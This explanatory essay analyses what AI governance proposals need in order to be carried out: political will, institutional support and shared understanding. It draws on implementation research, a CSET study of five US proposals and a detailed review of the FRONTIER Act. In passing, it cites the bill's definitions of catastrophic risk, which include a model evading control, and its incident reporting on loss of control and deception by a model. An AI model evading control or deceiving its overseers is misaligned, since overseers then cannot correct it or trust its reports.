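# Political will, institutional support and shared understanding as conditions for carrying out AI governance proposals

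## The three conditions and where the idea comes from

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and tell applicants about the tools. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 possible breaches across 32 companies, where the responsible city agency had found one. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

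An AI governance proposal is a proposed law, rule, standard or voluntary scheme to steer how people develop or use AI. Implementing it means adopting, funding, applying and enforcing it. A well-designed proposal can fail at any of these steps, so anyone who drafts or judges one has reason to ask in advance what its success depends on.

In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, identified the assumptions behind five American proposals (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025). The proposals are mostly about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), and all five assign tasks to particular people and bodies. The researchers argue that whether those people and bodies can do the tasks depends on political will, institutional support and a shared conceptual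 understanding of how to reduce AI risk. They write that abilities are "shaped by factors including" these three, which allows for other factors, and they don't call any of the three indispensable.

Political will means committed support among enough decision makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. Narayanan and colleagues give two reasons for needing it. Companies may resist regulation and spend money lobbying against it, and a government with limited resources has to give up something else when it makes AI a priority. For example, they say the US government is unlikely to have the technical staff to govern AI without the will to recruit and keep them. This example also shows that the conditions overlap, since an agency may be understaffed because the legislature had little will to govern AI.

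Institutional support is the money, staff, legal authority, logistics and access that let an actor do its task. CSET's narrower version covers financial resources and logistical services, on the grounds that these help a wider range of groups contribute to safety standards and gain access to frontier systems. Legal authority also belongs in the definition, because an inspector with a large budget but no right to see the documents cannot inspect much.

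Shared understanding is enough agreement on terms and methods that different people apply the same guidance in the same way. A proposal can tell developers to manage risk without explaining how if everyone concerned already agrees on what that involves. If they do not, the disagreement may stay hidden until they try to apply the guidance.

Developers are the companies that build frontier systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Legislators pass laws and approve funding. Regulators apply the laws and punish breaches; the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, does this for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Testing institutes are government bodies that examine frontier systems but are not regulators. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI). Third-party evaluators, such as the nonprofit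 METR, are outside organisations that test a developer's systems or audit its safety practices.

A single bill can depend on many different actors. California's SB 1047, one of the five proposals in the CSET study, would have required developers to write safety protocols and hire outside auditors, a state agency to keep the definition of a covered model up to date, and operators of computing clusters to identify their customers. It would have left lawsuits to the state's Attorney General. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so their ability to carry out these tasks was never tested.

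### Four stages, and what each one needs

Classic implementation researchers would not have counted that veto as an implementation failure. In *The Policy Implementation Process*, Van Meter and Van Horn (1975) define implementation as beginning only after a legislature has passed the law and committed the funds. That boundary makes sense for a school programme whose main difficulties arise in the schools, but it fits AI rules less well, because the companies that would have to comply can fight a rule both before the vote and when its budget is decided. Dividing implementation into adoption, funding, application and enforcement includes those earlier fights.

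Adoption depends mostly on political will. SB 1047 had enough of it in the legislature and not enough in the governor's office, and one missing decision maker was sufficient to end it. The wider American record points the same way: the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes a high volume of AI legislation introduced around the country and few enacted laws, most of them narrow. (For a voluntary scheme, adoption is a company's decision to sign, and the will in question is the company's.)

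Institutional support is the decisive condition at the funding stage, when it is either created or not. Creating it still takes political will, because finding money for the office that runs a rule is duller work for legislators than passing and announcing the rule.

Applying a law depends most on shared understanding, because someone has to decide which tools the law covers and what counts as an adequate audit. For Local Law 144, this took more than one round of rule-making. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* dates from a second round, when the city was still specifying how the law would work. The city had few precedents to copy, because the law was one of the first in the world to mandate an independent bias audit of algorithmic systems.

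Enforcement depends most on institutional support, with political will nearly as important. The Comptroller's complaints about New York's enforcement agency were largely operational, including poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of companies' compliance. But by November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency. It cited more funding, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who had brought an enforcement-minded approach from the Federal Trade Commission. The forecast concerns the agency's work in general, so it is weak evidence about the hiring law in particular. Because political will and resources increased together, we cannot tell from this case which was responsible for the change.

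### The same idea before AI

Researchers were asking why governments fail to carry out their own decisions long before anyone proposed to regulate AI. The usual starting point is Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's 1973 study of a federal economic development programme in Oakland, California. According to Hill and Hupe's summary in *Implementing Public Policy*, its central argument is that when a programme depends on a chain of agencies that must each cooperate, small shortfalls at each link add up to a large one at the end. If each of *n* links holds independently with probability *p*, the whole chain holds with probability *p*ⁿ. A chain of ten links therefore has about a 60 per cent chance of holding if *p* is 95 per cent, and about a 35 per cent chance if *p* is 90 per cent.

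This is probably too gloomy. Hill and Hupe report an objection by Bowen (1982) that agencies deal with each other repeatedly, so game theory describes them better than independent coin tosses do, and cooperation is much more likely in repeated games. Still, a proposal that needs six bodies to agree is more likely to fail than one that needs two.

In 1984 the British scholars Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn listed ten preconditions for "perfect implementation", their term for an ideal against which to measure real programmes, much as economists use perfect competition. They had no three-part scheme in mind, but most of the ten fit one fairly easily.

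| Hogwood and Gunn's precondition | Nearest of the three conditions |
|---|---|
| Outside circumstances impose no crippling constraints | Political will, where the constraint is political opposition; otherwise none |
| Adequate time and sufficient resources | Institutional support |
| The right combination of resources at each stage | Institutional support |
| A valid theory of cause and effect | None: a matter of the proposal's design |
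| A direct link between cause and effect | None: a matter of the proposal's design |
| One implementing agency, or very few dependencies on others | Institutional support, especially authority and access |
| Complete understanding of, and lasting agreement on, objectives | Shared understanding, with some political will |
| Tasks specified in full detail and correct sequence | Shared understanding |
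| Perfect communication and coordination | Shared understanding and institutional support |
| Those in authority can obtain perfect obedience | Political will and legal authority |

The two rows about cause and effect show a limit of the three conditions. A rule based on a mistaken idea of what makes AI systems safe will fail even with an enthusiastic government, a well-funded agency and a common vocabulary. Narayanan and colleagues rightly treat whether a proposal's mechanisms would achieve its objectives as a separate question.

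Daniel Mazmanian and Paul Sabatier, two American scholars, had produced a shorter list a few years earlier and made a bolder claim for it. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research* (Sabatier, 1986) restates their claim that six conditions are "sufficient and generally necessary" for carrying out a law's objectives. Clear and consistent objectives correspond to shared understanding. A legal structure that encourages compliance, with few opportunities for a veto and usable sanctions, is institutional support in the form of authority. Committed and skilful officials combine will with capacity, and continuing support from interest groups, legislatures and executives is political will. An adequate causal theory falls outside the three, as it does in the longer list, and so does the absence of social or economic upheavals that undermine the programme.

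Sabatier notes that the drafters of a statute can settle its objectives, causal theory and legal structure, but the other conditions depend mainly on political and economic pressure afterwards. This matters a good deal for AI because most of the political will a law needs has to last for years after the vote, and drafting cannot guarantee that it will.

### The view from the front line

All these lists start from a decision made at the top and identify what might prevent it from being carried out as intended, which is why critics call the approach "top-down". *Policy implementation*, a chapter in the textbook *Making Health Policy*, collects the standard objections: the approach neglects everyone except central decision makers, it works poorly where several agencies and policies overlap, it treats policies as fixed although they change during implementation, and its preconditions are almost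 never all present.

The best-known alternative came from Michael Lipsky, who studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Lipsky argued that their decisions, routines and coping devices "effectively become the public policies they carry out". These officials have wide discretion, too many cases and too few resources. They cope by sorting people into types and processing them in bulk, and what citizens receive results from that sorting, regardless of the statute. The textbook chapter gives a later example from South Africa, where nurses in a busy clinic approved in principle of a 1996 policy of free care. But the policy raised their workload without adding staff or medicines, and nobody had consulted them about it. They were slow to grant free access to some groups of patients.

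Hill and Hupe read Lipsky as saying that front-line officials mostly want to do the job well, and that tighter control from above adds to the pressures that make them cut corners. They think it is a bad misreading to take him as saying only that such staff are hard to control. Lipsky wrote about public services, not software audits, but the lesson applies fairly directly to AI governance. Whoever reviews a company's paperwork under Local Law 144 decides in practice what the law forbids, and so does an evaluator who has a week to judge whether a model is dangerous. Giving these people stricter instructions without more time or better access may well make their work worse.

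Scholars disagree about what Hogwood and Gunn meant by their checklist of ten conditions. The textbook chapter says they drew it up to show that the top-down approach was unrealistic. Hill and Hupe say they defended that approach, on the ground that voters elect the people at the top, and offered propositions that policy makers can read as advice. On either reading, nobody expected a real programme to meet all ten conditions.

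Sabatier conceded most of the criticism of his framework but defended the distinction between making a policy and carrying it out. Without it, he argued, nobody can tell whether elected politicians or civil servants are responsible for a result, and there is no fixed policy to evaluate. The two camps are closer on substance than on method. Najam (1995), in *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation*, reviewed both and found that they identified much the same factors, which he grouped as the policy's content, its institutional context, the commitment of those who implement it, their capacity, and the support or opposition of the groups it affects. Commitment and outside support are close to political will, and capacity and context are close to institutional support. Shared understanding is not a separate factor and has to be inferred from content and commitment, so the older literature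 supports it somewhat less than the other two.

### Strictly necessary or merely helpful

"Precondition" can mean something a proposal cannot succeed without, or something that improves its chances. What to do when a condition is missing depends on which meaning applies, and only evidence about that condition can establish which one does.

Sabatier's own evidence weakened the case for his list of conditions. By 1986 researchers had applied the framework to 24 cases, only seven of which he and Mazmanian had picked. Support from the implementing agency probably mattered most consistently. Insisting on clear and consistent objectives had been a mistake, because very few programmes had them, either at the start or a decade later, and some did well enough without them. Norway's regional colleges, for example, had to serve local students and local research while meeting national academic standards.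 After ten years they were satisfactory on every count but excellent on very few.

Legal authority seemed harder to do without. California's coastal commissions were more successful at protecting scenic views, where they had all the legal power they needed, than at opening beaches to the public, which required cooperation from at least half a dozen other agencies. A testing institute that can examine a model only if the developer agrees also depends on others' cooperation.

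People can develop the will to carry out a policy after it is imposed on them, though someone must first have the will to impose it. The Rand Corporation, an American research institute, studied 293 local school projects under four federal programmes in the 1970s and concluded that local capacity and will mattered most, and that money alone did not secure success. In *The Rand Change Agent Study Revisited* (1990), McLaughlin kept the first finding but thought the study had overrated people's initial motivation. The projects had been largely voluntary, so Rand had seen little of what happens under compulsion. Another federal programme, Title I, had required school districts to evaluate their teaching projects and involve parents in running them, and local educators objected to both. When the government later dropped the two requirements, parental involvement ended in all but a few districts.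 Evaluation continued, and most of the districts that kept up a strong effort did so because staff had come to find it useful.

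## Listing what a proposal assumes

To test any of the three conditions, an analyst needs to know which actor has to meet it and for which task. Bills rarely give that information in one place. An assumption is anything that must be true for a proposal to work, whether or not the text mentions it. Many assumptions are unwritten, so the analyst has to look for them. For example, a bill may require a company to hire an independent auditor without mentioning that competent auditors have to exist.

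### Four questions, taken in pairs

Narayanan and colleagues begin with four questions about a proposal: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. They think a proposal needs at least a goal and a way to reach it, since a goal alone is only an aspiration.

New York City's Local Law 144 is narrow enough to illustrate the steps. Its purpose is to limit bias in hiring (why). It covers automated hiring tools (what), assigns tasks to employers, independent auditors and a city agency (who), and relies on audits and on notices to applicants (how).

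These answers reveal a proposal's assumptions mainly when the analyst compares two of them and asks what would have to be true for them to fit together. Pairing "who" with "how" shows that the proposal assumes the auditors can audit this kind of software and the agency can spot an employer that skipped the audit. Judging by the state Comptroller's review, the assumption about the agency looks false. Pairing "how" with "why" shows that the proposal also assumes an audit and a notice will reduce bias, which happens only if employers drop or repair the tools that do badly, or if applicants can do something useful with the notice.

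The CSET researchers pair "who" with "how" to ask whether actors can do their tasks. They combine "why", "what" and "how" to ask whether the tools would achieve the goal. They use "why" alone to derive two assumptions, one about which risks matter and one about who should have primary oversight. They do not pair "who" with "what", but that pairing is worth adding because it exposes gaps in legal authority.

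The last step is to sort the results. An appendix to the CSET study lists four kinds of assumption:

- Factual assumptions concern the state of the world, for example that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe.
- Capacity assumptions concern the expertise and resources of the actors.
- Mechanism assumptions concern whether a technique is feasible and effective.
- Normative assumptions concern values, for example that government and not industry should do most of the overseeing.

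Sorting assumptions by kind helps because each kind needs different evidence. Budgets and staff numbers can settle a capacity assumption, while a mechanism assumption needs trials or experience from other industries. No experiment will settle a normative assumption. Implementation depends on whether enough decision makers accept it, which is largely a matter of political will. Capacity assumptions correspond closely to institutional support. Shared understanding has no category of its own and is often an unstated part of the others. For example, "Developers can turn high-level guidance into practice" assumes both that developers have the skill and that they and regulators mean the same thing by "managing risk."

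The four kinds also depend on one another. Narayanan and colleagues give the example that a belief in government oversight depends on the government having the resources to provide it. They recommend looking for sets of assumptions that must all be true together, though they did not do this themselves.

Each assumption should be worded specifically enough that evidence could refute it. "Government has the capacity to regulate AI" is too vague. A more specific version is "A new office will have enough qualified staff to write licensing rules within 180 days," which could turn out to be false and which an analyst can start checking today.

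### What five American proposals take for granted

The CSET team tried its procedure on five texts. OpenAI published its approach to frontier risk in October 2023, in response to a British government request before that year's AI Safety Summit. The AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups released *Zero Trust AI Governance* in August 2023. Twenty-four scholars wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* and last revised it in November 2023. The fourth text is SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, and the fifth is the short *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, which four US senators produced in April 2024.

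The team wanted proposals that dealt with frontier AI, named concrete actions and came from different kinds of authors. *Zero Trust AI Governance* is an exception to the frontier AI criterion because it focuses on consumer safety and competition.

The five proposals overlap most in the processes they assume. All five depend on safety and risk management frameworks or standards, on information sharing between developers, users and government, and on company disclosures about AI development. Four require a way to ensure compliance and a way to monitor AI's effects. Three require a system for reporting incidents.

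The proposals also make similar assumptions about the people who would carry them out. Four of the five assume that government has enough talent and capacity for technical tasks such as setting standards. Four assume that an auditing ecosystem exists, with the capacity and access to audit AI systems. Four assume that developers can turn high-level guidance into practice.

The proposals agree much less on which techniques work. Preventing the theft of models, watermarking AI output, tracing harms to their source and monitoring the use of computing power each appear in only two or three proposals, and not always the same ones. Four proposals include identifying and tracking risks before they cause harm. Only SB 1047 assumes that developers can shut a model down completely and that computing providers can cut a customer off.

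Narayanan and colleagues conclude that policymakers can act under uncertainty by working on the assumptions that proposals share. Investing in auditors, for instance, would help several proposals at once. That is sensible, but the counts measure how many proposals rely on an assumption, not whether it is true. If four proposals need auditors and there are too few, all four are at risk. The researchers cite work on barriers to third-party auditing, including badly scoped standards and auditors who are not independent.

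There are other reasons to be cautious with these numbers. Five American proposals, mostly from 2023 and 2024, cannot represent AI governance in general, and the researchers do not claim that they represent even their own sectors. An assumption counts as shared if as few as two proposals contain it. A blank cell in the study's tables means that a proposal does not explicitly address an assumption, not that it rejects it. Two of the five, for example, do not address whether developers can prevent model theft. Their authors may think the problem unimportant, or important but far from solved. Some entries also required judgement. The team classed SB 1047 as relying mainly on government oversight, although it would have made developers civilly liable.

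Timing is a more serious gap for implementation. The team left out *when* to govern because the proposals rarely discussed the order of events. It wrote every assumption in the present tense, while acknowledging that the authors might have meant either that auditors already exist or that they would exist later. Whether a proposal works can depend on that difference. An assumption about an actor can also stop being true. OpenAI's text gave work to its Superalignment team, which the company disbanded within seven months.

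### The FRONTIER Act, task by task

The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) came after the CSET study and is a good test of the procedure because it assigns tasks to many different actors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that it had not yet had a committee hearing by mid-September.

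*Why govern?* The announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, says the bill aims to protect the public from catastrophic risks and give developers a single national standard. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

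*What to govern?* The bill covers frontier models, which Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers fall into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it:

- Any frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours.
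- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and commission an annual audit of whether it complies with its own framework.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. It must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), which judges whether its safeguards are good enough and reports at least every six months.

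Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the rules and licenses the IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order that suspends or restricts a model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in can sue for penalties. The bill preempts state law only where a state imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. States keep their powers over the use of AI, the protection of minors and their own purchasing.

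Pairing these answers produces the following list. The last column describes the position in late 2026.

| Task | Actor | Resource it needs | Concept people must agree on | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which companies the Act covers | Developers; under secretary | Records of computing, revenue and spending | Computing power and money as signs of danger | The records do; the link to danger is open to dispute |
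| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Safety staff and senior managers with authority | "Widely-accepted" methods of reducing risk | Frameworks do; federal minimum requirements do not |
| Audit compliance every year | Third-party auditors | Technical staff and full access to records | "Generally accepted" auditing methods | Partly: some assessors work in the field, but standards are immature |
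| Judge whether safeguards are adequate | IVOs | A licence, experts free of industry ties, continuing access | "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" | No |
| Write rules, license IVOs, review reports | Under secretary | An office, money and specialist staff | What makes a verifier independent and its methods adequate | No |
| Report incidents | All frontier developers | Systems that detect incidents; a secure federal channel | "Loss of control" and deception by a model | Partly: the Act's federal channel does not exist |
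| Suspend a dangerous model | Secretary of Commerce | Technical assessors and evidence from inside the company | "Imminent" catastrophic risk | The post does; this statutory power does not |
| Sue developers that break the rules | US and state attorneys general | Lawyers with technical advice | What counts as a violation, including partial compliance | The offices do; their technical capacity is uncertain |
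| Limit new state duties | Courts | No new resource | "New substantive obligations" | Courts do; readings of the phrase differ |

The entry on auditors relies on *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes rigorous outside checks on developers' safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most third-party assessments draw on public information and publicly accessible products, and that standards for how companies work with assessors are at an early stage. When assessors see private information, developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A statutory right to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" reasonably necessary for the audit would improve on this, but it would not by itself produce the "generally accepted" methods that the same clause requires auditors to use.

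Several other concepts in the table are weaker than they look. "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" means enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Somebody has to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic. Under the bill, each organization applying to be an IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary decides whether they are adequate. Unless the rules narrow the choice substantially, two competent IVOs could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions.

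The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But a catastrophic risk is a chance of disaster, and that chance can exist today even if the disaster is years away. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary suspend a model over such a distant harm. A developer facing suspension would certainly ask a court to read the power more narrowly, and the court might well do so.

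People already disagree about preemption. The summary from Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes it as preempting new state rules. On that reading, laws already in force might survive. (King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports the bill, so this is not an opponent looking for faults.)

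Sorting the list reveals assumptions that a task-by-task table leaves out. One factual assumption is that the thresholds capture the dangerous companies. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion before it earns anything and so avoid the top tier. It would also avoid the middle tier, which has a revenue test too. The bill lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though the under secretary must consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which would be a reason to lower it.

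The central mechanism assumption is that competition among IVOs will make them rigorous. King argues that developers will avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But developers might also avoid verifiers reputed to be strict, because each developer chooses and pays its own. To address this, the bill allows the under secretary to revoke the licence of an IVO whose work is poor. The mechanism therefore depends on a capacity assumption that the under secretary's office can recognise a bad assessment.

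The clearest normative dispute is over who decides whether to release a risky model. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that developers would make the initial decision by weighing costs and benefits themselves, despite a strong incentive to release. More auditors would not resolve that objection, because it is about who should have the power to decide.

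### Writing down an aspiration as a fact

The assumption "independent organisations verify the largest developers' safeguards" describes what the sponsors hope will happen, though it is easy to list without further comment. Fathom, which favours independent verification, predicts that a competitive market of verifiers "will work", and King expects former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government institutes to set up independent verification organisations. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* states that an independent private assurance market "does not yet exist", and argues that the government should therefore provide assurance until one develops.

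The drafters anticipated part of the problem. The duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the under secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", or 90 days after a company enters the top tier if that is later. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are and whether they can meet demand. Making the duty depend on IVO capacity is good drafting because it turns a doubtful assumption into a condition. The condition is weak, though, because one IVO able to take one client starts the one-year period for every very large developer.

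The bill makes the annual compliance audit compulsory a year after enactment, whether or not enough competent auditors exist. Preemption has no start date of its own, so it would apply from enactment. If it covers existing state laws, then for up to a year neither a state nor the federal government could enforce a duty to publish a safety framework. If the under secretary takes the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and licenses an IVO on the same day, very large developers would have until about eighteen months after enactment to hire one. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so the wait could be much longer.

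ARI says that the verification market "will take years to set up" while preemption would be immediate. The estimate of "years" is a guess by a group that opposes the clause, but the difference in timing is in the bill text. A list of assumptions in the present tense would hide that difference, because "IVOs exist" and "states may not add duties" would appear to begin on the same day. Listing each assumption with a date and the event that would make it true largely prevents this mistake.

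### Giving several tasks to one scarce actor

Each row of the table can look feasible even when the proposal as a whole is not. Narayanan and colleagues warn that policymakers may overburden auditors or experts by giving the same ones work under several proposals. A single bill can also overburden an actor this way, and re-sorting the table by actor and adding up each one's work will show where.

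The under secretary has five jobs due within 180 days of enactment. Three are sets of regulations: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. The other two are confidential reporting systems, one for safety incidents and one for catastrophic risks. The under secretary must then issue licences, review every incident report from a developer, keep a public register, handle disputes over redactions, review the framework rules each year and advise on emergency orders.

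*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the office that would do all this has as its only basis one line in the bill's definitions. The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special hiring powers. Large developers pay a fee that covers only the cost of registration. Under the sponsors' June discussion draft, CAISI would have run the licensing scheme with an authorised $100 million a year, wider powers to charge fees, and permission to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

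The LessWrong post predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office" if the bill passes in roughly its current form. That may be too pessimistic, since Congress can amend the newly introduced text or fund the office through a separate spending bill. Borrowing staff from CAISI, now called CAISSI, would help only a little. The centre receives $10 million a year and had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

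One argument for giving so much to one office is that splitting the work among five agencies would bring back the long chain that Pressman and Wildavsky warned about. But with a single office, one vacancy or missing budget line can stop the framework rules, the licences and the reporting channels all at once. An analyst should therefore ask how much the office could do in its first 180 days with the staff it is likely to have, and which tasks could wait.

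Evaluators are probably the scarcer actors. The Act would require compliance audits of every large developer and continuing assessments of every very large one. Developers would also have to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess their risks and safeguards. Illinois's SB 315 also calls for independent audits, as IAPP's *A View from DC* notes, although federal preemption might remove that requirement. This work needs people who understand frontier models, and many of them have worked for the companies they would assess.

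The bill's independence rules shrink the pool further. A compliance auditor and a developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry. An IVO may subcontract specialised work, but its subcontractors must meet the same conflict-of-interest and technical requirements. If three IVOs each name the same small testing company in their licence applications, the under secretary will see three qualified applicants even though only one team can do the work.

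## Judging whether governments are willing to act

The FRONTIER Act assigns most of its tasks to a new federal office but authorises no money for it. Funding depends on Congress, and then on a president who may not want the office. An analyst therefore needs a more reliable way to judge political will than intuition.

### A definition with parts

Post, Raile and Raile (2010), in *Defining Political Will*, quote an earlier researcher, Hammergren, who called political will "the slipperiest concept in the policy lexicon". They wanted a definition precise enough to show which part of it is missing in a given case. On their account, political will exists when decision makers meet four requirements:

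- There are enough of them to get a measure adopted and carried out.
- They see the same problem and have put it on the official agenda.
- They have committed themselves to acting.
- They support broadly the same remedy, and it could work.

How much support is enough depends on who can block the measure. Political scientists call these people veto players. A US federal law needs a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature, and in the Senate it usually takes 60 votes to end debate. Post and colleagues describe how the Democrats lost their sixtieth vote in a special election in Massachusetts during the health reform of 2009 and 2010, which complicated the bill's passage. Officials who apply a law can also be veto players, because they can quietly fail to apply it.

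Politicians need to agree on a remedy, as well as on the problem, before they can act. American politicians largely accept that the Social Security pension system faces a shortfall. When Post and colleagues wrote, some wanted private accounts and others wanted higher taxes with lower benefits, and little happened because neither side could win.

The requirement that the remedy could work is meant to rule out insincere support. A legislature can pass a law but underfund it, study an issue "to death", or fire one official without changing the system. Post and colleagues admit that commitment is the hardest part to observe. They look for indirect signs, such as public promises that would be embarrassing to break and pressure from the voters and donors an official depends on.

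In *Identifying and Assessing Political Will for Anti-Corruption Efforts*, written for the US foreign aid agency, Brinkerhoff (1999) proposed five indicators of political will: who took the initiative, how carefully reformers analysed the problem, and whether they mobilised support, applied credible sanctions and kept going. An assessor rates each from high to low. A low rating on one or two does not mean that will is absent, since some governments have become committed to reforms that outsiders started, and McLaughlin saw much the same in American school districts.

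Combining the two schemes gives a checklist for an AI governance proposal. The last column lists evidence that people often accept too easily.

| Question | Evidence to look for | Evidence that misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block the proposal, and where does each stand? | Votes and stated positions of committee chairs, chamber leaders, the president or governor, and the agency concerned | Many supporters with no say in the decision |
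| Do they describe the same problem? | Similar terms in their speeches and bills | General worry about "AI" |
| Do they back the same remedy? | Sponsors gathering behind one text | A large number of competing bills |
| Who took the initiative? | Officials who started work before a scandal forced them to | A bill's date of introduction |
| What analysis did they do? | Hearings, cost estimates, drafts revised after criticism | A commission whose advice nobody has to answer |
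| Whom have they mobilised? | Allies who will spend time or money on the proposal | Endorsements that cost nothing |
| What would retreat cost them? | Specific promises to voters who care about the issue | Statements vague enough to fit any outcome |
| Will they pay for it and punish breaches? | Budget lines, usable penalties, cases brought | Large fines that no office has the staff to impose |
| Have they kept at it? | Work that continues after the headlines stop | One announcement |

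The two schemes differ on whether ability counts as part of will. Post and colleagues include it, because otherwise a government could get credit for a law it never meant to fund. Brinkerhoff later separated the two more sharply. His 2010 brief for the U4 anti-corruption resource centre, *Unpacking the concept of political will to confront corruption*, points out that leaders may avoid making a promise because they doubt they can keep it, and that outsiders then mistake weakness for unwillingness. For AI, it works best to separate evidence of will from evidence of ability. A legislature's refusal to fund an office is evidence about will, while a shortage of engineers whom the office could hire at any realistic salary belongs under institutional support.

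### Scoring before the result is known

People tend to say that political will was missing when a reform fails and that it must have been present when one succeeds. *Corruption and Political Will*, from the Duke Center for International Development, objects that the idea explains no outcome because it can be made to fit all of them. The British government note *Understanding Change as Politics not Political Will* quotes the researcher Marquette, who compares the phrase to "a resigned shrug to end a difficult conversation".

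The objection is fair, and Brinkerhoff proposed indicators partly to avoid circular explanations after the fact. Post and colleagues define political will by intention, which should also prevent them, but they reintroduce the circularity by allowing that successful implementation may be evidence that political will existed earlier.

An analyst should complete the checklist before the outcome is known and record the date, the evidence and the result they expect. If a high score is followed by failure, that is evidence against the scorer's judgment or the checklist. The analyst should also score institutional support on the same day. Otherwise, "they were willing but had no staff" could be used afterwards to excuse any wrong forecast.

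Some evidence can be used for one stage and not another. The passage of a law can help predict whether legislators will fund it, but using it to show that they had the will to pass the law would be circular.

The checklist has not been proven as a forecasting tool. Brinkerhoff called his model preliminary and said it needed testing, and Post and colleagues offer a way to measure political will, not a causal theory. Nobody has established how much weight each answer deserves, so adding them up would give false precision. A firm refusal from one veto player probably matters more than a good average across the answers.

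### What voters think and how much they care

News coverage of AI politics often treats four different things as one: public opinion, how much voters care, commitment among officials with a veto, and willingness to enforce a rule once it exists. In *Defining Public Will*, Raile, Raile and colleagues (2014) argue that even public will requires more than majority opinion, because it also takes resolve to act and to keep acting. In *Measuring Political Will*, Stachowiak, Afflerback and Howlett cite a description of elected officials' will as a combination of opinion, its intensity and the importance of the issue.

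American opinion favours more caution about AI. In an AP-NORC poll of US adults, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

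Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent of adults nationally supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 per cent were opposed. The question at least mentions a drawback, though most people would not notice a slower industry. In the same poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and about half of that group were very concerned.

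Public support for slowing AI development varies with how the question is asked. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent chose to slow down. But a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, asked whether slowing down would be good or bad. Only 55 per cent said good and 13 per cent said bad, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports. Nearly a third were unsure or did not answer, so they have no settled view for a politician to represent.

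How much voters care about AI is measured separately, and in early summer they did not care much. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. Human extinction from AI seemed likely to 27 per cent of them, but just 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that highly.

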